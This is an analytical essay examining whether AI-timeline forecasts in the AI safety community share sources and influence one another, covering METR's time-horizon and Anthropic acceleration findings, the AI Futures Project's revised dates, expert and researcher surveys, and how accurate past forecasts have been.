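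The survey covered only whom people moved towards, so it could not detect people moving away from someone's view. Another commenter described "anti-deference", which means rejecting a view because of who holds it. If the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current methods can't produce AGI, people who have stopped taking him seriously may become even more confident that it is coming soon. The commenter also suspected the community of ignoring whole fields relevant to timelines, such as mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology. Nobody has measured how common anti-deference is. It would make forecasts more alike, much as deference does, because everyone who reacts against the same sceptic moves in the same direction.

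### From biological anchors to time horizons

In the early 2020s, many people in the community took their dates for transformative AI from Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation training such an AI would take by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. The report then projected when somebody could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms.

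Readers could put their own numbers into this framework. One of Clarke's examples of good practice was a person who says they did this after thinking for half an hour, got a median of 2030, and still don't know whether they accept all the assumptions. Such a forecast is partly independent, because the forecaster chose some of the numbers but inherited the structure and any numbers they didn't change. Cotra took the figure for algorithmic progress mainly from one paper, which measured how much the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, had fallen over the years. The figure proved much too low, which made the forecasts of everyone who kept it too late, so shared errors can also make AI look further away.

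By 2026 the most influential common source was METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project used it in its original model to estimate when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called METR's trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence for forecasting this milestone. Over the previous three months, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Three of the four main reasons they listed concerned METR's measurements: a new version of the test, results for newly tested models, and a shorter estimated doubling time for the time horizon. They also gave a little weight to researchers inside AI companies who expected automation even sooner.

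In February 2026 a researcher at METR in turn published a second forecast, using a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. The AI Futures Project's own forecast had drawn on METR's tests of AI models. The two forecasts share a basic structure, so a mistake in that structure could affect both. A reader who knows METR as the organisation that collects the data might still take the second forecast as independent confirmation of the first. The reader could also count METR's measurements twice, once as data and again as part of the AI Futures Project's date.

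Cotra, whom the 2022 respondents trusted most after themselves, was also stating predictions as time horizons by 2026, while working at METR (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January Cotra had guessed that the best model at the end of 2026 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra's guess already looked much too cautious.

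Many forecasts depend on METR's time-horizon measure, so its weaknesses matter more than those of an ordinary benchmark. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all the tasks in an expanded set. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take people. METR had treated each task's human time as exact, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none, so METR had to estimate the time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts that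 depend on the speed of the trend are therefore better supported than those that depend on how capable a model is today. But the reanalysis used METR's data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, even the doubling time could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data needed to check this.

### Three methods that agreed

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project wanted alternatives to the time horizon, partly because nobody knew how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland and colleagues added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how much faster software engineers work with AI. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging.

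Whether the result should encourage other forecasters depends on where the inputs came from. The uplift method assumes that the extra speed from AI keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

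METR and other forecasters helped to set even these numbers, none of which is a time horizon. Kokotajlo got a lower bound for the current speedup from a METR study of software developers. His other evidence included a survey of Anthropic employees, who on average reported working four times as fast, and a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Anthropic's surveys suggested the extra speed was doubling roughly every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo chose five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought it was doubling more slowly.

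With three and a half months, the same calculation gives November 2027, so deference could have delayed Kokotajlo's answer by about six months. Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's then counts part of Lifland's judgement twice. Readers can spot this only because Kokotajlo disclosed the deference, as Clarke had asked forecasters to do.

The staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the staff survey in it was little help in judging the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about what appears to be the survey Kokotajlo used, including doubts about what Anthropic asked and how long employees spent answering. Kokotajlo accepted that employees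 probably exaggerate, but replied that a constant exaggeration would not explain why their estimates rose so fast. This is a fair reply unless employees' enthusiasm has been rising too.

Revenue comes closest to an independent check, because customers decide what to pay without consulting METR's graph. Forecasters still need a good deal of judgement to infer from a company's sales when it will no longer need human programmers.

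### November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case of one source changing many forecasts. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

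METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

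METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, but that its team members disagreed with one another.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, discussed most of these limitations and still considered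 the central finding significant.

Outsiders could not check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions covered METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the full version either. Anyone outside the project who accepts the 80% figure is therefore deferring to METR.

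Deferring to METR here may well be sensible. Its staff had seen the evidence and had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests they weren't just confirming what their friends believed. METR also disagreed with Anthropic on some points. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic invited METR in, supplied the data and decided what readers could see, while preparing to sell shares to the public.

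Five days after METR published its report, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They named the report as the biggest single influence among many. They calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is a 90% increase, and 80% of that is about 72%. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November.

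If METR's lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4, is right and AI still accounts for 80% of it, then by the same arithmetic AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a forecaster who trusted the lower estimate would have had much less reason to change their date than one who trusted the higher.

Lifland and colleagues combined several methods, and most of them pointed to 2027.

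| Method | Main input or assumption | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rate of progress | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that workers report | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks | A graph from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup per point on the capabilities index | Self-reports and the index | July or December 2027 |
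| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | The 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The six methods provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, because much of their input comes from METR's report and Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its benchmark scores exaggerate its progress, several rows would be too early for the same reason. Using several methods does protect against a bad assumption in one way of extending the trend, since that assumption needn't affect the others.

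Other forecasters revised their views at about the same time. Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" towards shorter timelines, if one takes METR's findings at face value. Mowshowitz treated Christiano's new forecasts as another prominent reaction to the report.

These revisions are connected by more than their common source. Cotra, whose article appeared four days before the AI Futures Project's, thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments and Greenblatt for help with the modelling. Davidson's model is one of the six methods in the AI Futures Project's update, and Christiano has old ties to METR. Five leading forecasters shortened their timelines in one month, but their revisions came from far fewer than five separate investigations.

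Cotra's article repeated METR's number, and Cotra then calculated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers for overall progress to double. Progress comes from bigger training runs and better algorithms. The training runs weren't growing unusually fast, so algorithms must have been improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying researchers' work by four doubles the rate of improvement, and multiplying it by nine triples it. Cotra therefore got a speedup of four to nine times, then raised it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

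This agreed surprisingly well with the roughly twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's employees were reporting informally. One number comes from benchmark scores and the other from people's impressions, so their agreement is some evidence for the speedup. But both measurements come from the same company, and Cotra said the true speedup could easily be much more or less than tenfold.

### Evidence or permission

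In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that so many people were surprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for some time that progress inside the companies was speeding up. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times for one of its models. In a later article, Mowshowitz asked readers whether they had really needed "three people from METR" to believe it.

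On this account, many forecasters had ignored the evidence until a source they respected repeated it. Some of them may indeed have been deferring to that source, but a better reason for waiting is that AI companies have a financial interest in seeming to improve quickly. A careful reader should therefore give more weight to outsiders who have examined the companies' data. METR's report also included new scores from unreleased models, which showed that progress had kept accelerating. Public models alone, as Mowshowitz acknowledged, could support the view that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

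Not everyone revised their forecasts as much. Mowshowitz made only minor changes, having made the major ones earlier. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then grew uncomfortable with how quickly people were revising. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate that research, but expect progress towards superintelligence to stall for lack of data from other fields. METR's findings don't bear on whether it will stall, so they give these people little reason to change their forecasts.

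Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, which is a different quantity. If Tadepalli is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration than it seems, and the feedback loop that worries forecasters is weaker.

Tadepalli's change of mind took about two weeks and happened in public. Critics could also examine the parts of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had left visible, and some did, so the November revisions were not a pure information cascade.

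### When a shared source is a good one

Forecasters who share a source aren't necessarily conforming, since experts in any field use the same good data, as when astronomers rely on one telescope. A forecaster who ignored METR's measurements to be independent would just be less well informed. It is harder to tell whether forecasters would have reached similar views without METR.

The *AI 2027* team says its members' views predated METR's time-horizon graph, which came out in March 2025, weeks before the scenario. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the article that announced the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2027 when work began in the summer of 2024 and had moved to 2028 by publication. So METR's graph can't have caused his short timelines, though it may have made them more persuasive to others. It is less clear whether Kokotajlo's readers formed their views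 independently of him, since he was already one of the people whom respondents named in 2022.

The AI Futures Project also considered deferring to experts in general and decided against it. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its team found "nothing close to an expert consensus" to follow, and little sign that most experts had thought much about forecasting AGI. This is a reasonable ground for building a model instead, but the team later gave some weight to the views of colleagues and researchers at AI companies whom they knew and respected.

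Sharing a framework doesn't force people to agree. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used the same framework as the *AI 2027* team and reached much later dates. A framework specifies which quantities to estimate, but forecasters can still disagree about every one of them. This makes agreement within the AI Futures Project a little more informative, because the shared model didn't guarantee it. But the agreement also depends heavily on judgement, which is what colleagues are most likely to influence.

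Dwarkesh Patel's revision in November was based partly on separate evidence. He gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for expecting superintelligence by 2030. Mathematicians can check proofs themselves, with nothing redacted. That progress would have been a good reason to shorten one's timeline even if METR had never visited Anthropic.

But mathematics and METR's benchmarks both involve tasks with answers that somebody can check. If AI is improving much faster on such tasks than on open-ended work, as Kapoor and colleagues believe, then both sources will make it seem closer to replacing human researchers than it is. Forecasters could consult the two sources separately, defer to nobody, and still all make the same mistake. Better evidence would come from a second team, at a different company, measuring how well AI does the parts of research that nobody knows how to grade.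 A third success in mathematics would do little to reduce the risk of a shared mistake.

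## Whether people outside the community agree

If AI forecasters agree mainly because they share employers, funders and friends, then qualified people without those ties should agree with them less. Researchers have asked thousands of such people for their timelines, and the typical answers are decades later than the AI Futures Project's.

This fits the charge of groupthink, but there are other possible explanations. An outsider may give a later date because no colleague expects an early one, or because they have thought little about a question that Kokotajlo has studied for years. Outsiders also aren't necessarily more accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Outsiders read METR's reports too, so their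 agreement with the community would not be fully independent.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to survey the same people every month. The 339 original experts included 68 economists, most of them professors, and 76 people from the AI industry. The rest were computer scientists and AI policy researchers. To find industry experts, the institute looked at companies that train the largest models or have raised the most money, people credited with building leading language models, and people who have published AI research. It also accepted referrals, which can bring in people who know one another.

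Not all of these experts are outsiders. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and some of the policy researchers may depend on the donors who fund AI safety nonprofits. A better test would compare panellists with and without such ties.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

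These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they make the experts' forecasts look earlier than they are. Someone who held all the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress than the panel does. In November its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The median expert's views imply only about a 20% chance that AI will pass an easier test, beating the 90th-percentile professional, by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's report on Anthropic, but the gap already existed. In August, Kokotajlo put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, according to Lifland and colleagues. The panel's conditions about cost and majority agreement might add a few years to its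 dates, but are unlikely to add two decades.

The panel was much closer to the community on the near future, as the table shows. The task figures all refer to METR's time-horizon benchmark. The last row uses the writer Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
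| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median year in which AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median forecast of the longest task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Change since summer 2025 in AI's expected impact by 2040 | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |

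The median expert expects AI to handle a full day's programming by about 2030, but expects another twenty years or more before AGI. The disagreement with the community is mainly about those twenty years, and much of it probably comes from different views on how likely a software-only singularity is.

The panellists are also moving towards the community's view. In summer 2025, 38% of the experts thought "technology of the century" was AI's most likely level of impact by 2040. Nine months later, 53% of the same experts did. Superforecasters moved further, and their most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Outsiders may be reaching the same conclusions later because the evidence has become harder to dismiss, or the community's ideas may be spreading to them. The first explanation seems more likely for superforecasters, who have professional reputations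 for accuracy to protect and no obvious need to please AI safety researchers.

A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on the first surveys, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and about half to differences between people. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about.

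People who gave similar forecasts often had different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attributed the high valuations of AI companies to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. Forecasters who share a source or copy one another should tend to share reasons as well as numbers, so these differences are some evidence that the panellists think independently. They also mean that the panellists agree less than their numbers suggest.

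Economists outside the panel have been more sceptical still. In a related survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, 69 economists assessed a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI compresses years of research into days and outperforms any human software engineer. The median economist gave it a 10% chance. Economists on the panel gave it 20% when the institute asked them in February and March, though the later date may explain some of the difference. Even in the rapid scenario, the 69 economists expected the American economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year in 2050. Many of them evidently reject the usual predictions about the effects of powerful AI as well as its timing.

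### Inside and outside Anthropic

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

Groupthink at the company would produce a gap this wide, but so could ordinary experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Programmers at an AI company do work that AI is unusually good at. Even if they are right about their own work, they may be wrong to expect the same for nurses or electricians.

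People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Anthropic's staff therefore seem to reason about the economy much as other people do, but start from a higher estimate of what AI will be able to do. Selection could explain that higher estimate without any pressure from colleagues.

### Thousands of AI researchers

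AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results of the first three. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results of a fourth survey, from 2024, were "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review written in early 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

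| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey. It offered most of them $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to answer. The response rate was 15%, which is fairly normal for such a large survey.

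The dates in the last two columns should be close together. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet in 2023 the researchers' dates for the two events were 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the difference did not arise because different kinds of people answered them. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The occupations question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon, so respondents may have imagined physical work more vividly. They may also have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to.

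Another change of wording doubled the time forecast. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. It asked the other half for the probability that AI could do every task by certain years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away.

These gaps make it hard to speak of a consensus among AI researchers on timelines. A writer can quote 2047 to show that researchers expect human-level AI fairly soon, or 2116 to show the opposite. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people had reported the earlier date far more widely. This selective reporting could make outside experts seem to agree with the AI forecasting community more than they do, even if every report was accurate.

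Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers by combining the two questions and using medians instead of averages. The new forecast was a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of researchers' answers for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. On occupations, many answers for 2080 and 2100 were close to zero and many were close to certainty, so an average may describe a view that almost nobody holds.

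The researchers may not have noticed how much they disagreed, possibly because they had never compared their forecasts. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when AI would be able to do every task.

The surveys give some evidence that people outside a Californian social circle also expect AGI early. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. They were also less likely to respond, so a perfectly representative sample would, if anything, have given a slightly earlier date. Some of them may have since moved to the Bay Area, but it is hard to see why, as a group, they would be closer to its AI safety community than researchers who studied in North America.

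The community's belief in very fast progress after human-level AI gets less support. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of machines doing every task better than people, and a 60% chance that it would be within thirty years. The median researcher thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct. These medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although the forecast dates for human-level AI changed a good deal. Either the researchers have a stable view of the argument, or they choose "about even" when they don't know.

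### What researchers think about the danger

The surveys seem to support the community on danger. Grace and colleagues asked in three ways how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but that cannot explain the result, because AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

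People who have barely considered a question may answer 5% because it is a natural way to say "unlikely, but possible". In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute found that college graduates gave a median extinction risk of 5% when asked for a percentage. Others, asked for odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed by the format of the question, but their 5% does not show that thousands of them calculated the risk separately and reached the same answer.

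The 10% median also came from the wrong question for measuring the overall risk of extinction from AI. AI Impacts asked some people about extinction caused by future advances in AI, and their median was 5%. It asked others about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

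Opinion may also be shifting towards caution. In the 2023 survey, about 35% of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ too much to measure any change in opinion, but the newer result is evidence that worry about AI extends beyond a few nonprofits.

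### Whether the sceptics are insulated too

People in AI safety sometimes accuse sceptical AI researchers of groupthink in return. They say these researchers have never engaged with the arguments for AI risk, and dismiss them because everyone else in their laboratory does.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested part of this by surveying 111 people, mostly academics who had published at a major machine-learning conference. Their answers formed two clusters. One combined the views that AI is a tool without its own goals, that people can always switch it off, and that others exaggerate the danger. The other combined the views that advanced AI is more like an agent and that it will develop a drive to preserve itself. These opinions tended to go together, but that doesn't prove there are two separate camps of people.

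Many respondents did not know the safety literature. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's summary describes the 21% as the people who had heard of it, which is too strong because some others knew the name.) People who knew less about the concept were more likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks.

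However, the correlation was weak (−0.23), with knowledge of the concept accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of the correlation may also come from the roughly ten AI safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms from their jobs and were worried for the same reason they took those jobs. Most of these researchers came through a single fellowship programme.

Field also had people read a short passage, sometimes by a well-known writer on AI risk, and then asked for their opinions again. The passages had little effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after eight weeks. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for scepticism, at least among people as careful as those sceptics.

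People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Specialised vocabulary is unfamiliar to outsiders in any field, and 41% of the same respondents knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard subject in machine learning. Those most worried about AI were slightly less familiar with such subjects than the rest, so each side has gaps in its knowledge of the other's work.

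The counter-charge still has some force. If thousands of researchers have never encountered an important argument, they can all make the same mistake without knowing one another. Their agreement would then be no better evidence than agreement among friends. But ignorance of an argument matters only if the argument is good, and a survey of who knows it cannot show whether it is.

Field's most quoted result is that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents were divided on almost every more specific question. For example, 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The statement about concern drew wide agreement partly because respondents could accept it without committing to a date or a probability.

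### How a survey can produce agreement

LEAP gave a clearer example in 2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for reality at the end of that year. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute then reported that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress.

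The share of a panel that someone expects to choose "rapid" is different from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose Eva is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to be easily impressed and choose "rapid". Finn thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Asked what share will choose "rapid", both could reasonably answer 23%, although Eva gives rapid progress no chance. Finn could also answer zero, since that is the share he thinks most likely.

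The question can also make people look more alike than they are. A panellist who would call the AI of 2030 "rapid", but thinks most colleagues will call it "moderate", has to report the colleagues' opinion. The institute asked this way because it can reward people for predicting a future vote, whereas nobody can check a vague scenario directly. But a reader who wants to know whether experts agree needs the experts' own opinions.

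*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this problem and another one. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stall completely had to choose "slow", as did people who expected steady improvement, and someone who expected superintelligence had to choose "rapid". The three options can therefore hide the widest disagreements, and may also suggest to respondents that they should expect at least substantial progress.

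One of the report's authors replied that the panel understood "best matching", that the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but the institute later corrected the wording in the report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The critics and the institute had argued on the community's forum, so in this case, at least, its members caught an error that had made expert opinion look clearer than it was.

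The 2026 question about AGI has less of this problem. It also depends on what panellists will say, but it asks for the probability and date of a definite event, a majority agreeing that AGI exists. Its main weakness is that a cautious panel might take years to agree, which would push the forecast later.

### Who runs the surveys

Most of the organisations that measure outside opinion have ties to the community themselves. AI Impacts is based in Berkeley, and Grace accepts that its listed affiliations connect it with the AI safety community. Its 2024 paper acknowledges help from Cotra, Kokotajlo, Carlsmith and Greenblatt, among many others. The Forecasting Research Institute has worked with METR and received money from Open Philanthropy. Field did the survey during an AI safety fellowship that also paid for it. Anthropic surveyed its own employees.

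Grace doubts that funders have influenced the AI Impacts surveys, because money for such work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any funder, and much of it goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. AI Impacts also published its plan for the 2023 analysis in advance and has kept nearly all its questions the same since 2016. These practices protect well against adjusting the results, but they do less to address the choice of questions. A team of labour economists would probably have asked more about wages and less about extinction.

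If the organisers' sympathies distorted the answers, they most likely made the dates earlier and the risk estimates higher. That bias could have raised the 5% median for extinction, but it cannot explain why the researchers' dates are so much later than the community's. The organisers' connections make the disagreement on timelines more credible, because the organisers had little reason to look for it.

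## How accurate the forecasts have been

Once a forecast comes due, anyone can check it against the outcome without knowing whether the forecaster copied a friend's date or worked alone for a year. Track records also reveal correlated error, the tendency of forecasters to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. If ten people guess independently, and each is as likely to guess too high as too low, all ten will miss on the same side only about once in 500 attempts. So when nearly everyone misses on the same side, question after question, their errors are connected.

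Forecasters can make the same error without influencing one another. A freak storm makes every weather forecaster in a region wrong on the same day, even those who have never met. AI forecasters are especially exposed to shared surprises because one new model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks in a week. Twenty questions about AI may therefore provide only a few independent tests of forecasters' accuracy.

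### The persuasion tournament after three years

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a fair comparison of superforecasters and experts, because both answered the same questions in the same months. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

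The experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
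| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent tests, these ratios would multiply, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on progress in language models, so the evidence is probably closer to that of a single test, roughly 3 to 1. The experts also thought all four results unlikely, so they erred in the same direction as the superforecasters, but by less.

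Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth only in AI, where progress was fast. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, but specialists may tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field. If so, the AI experts scored better partly because their field happened to advance quickly.

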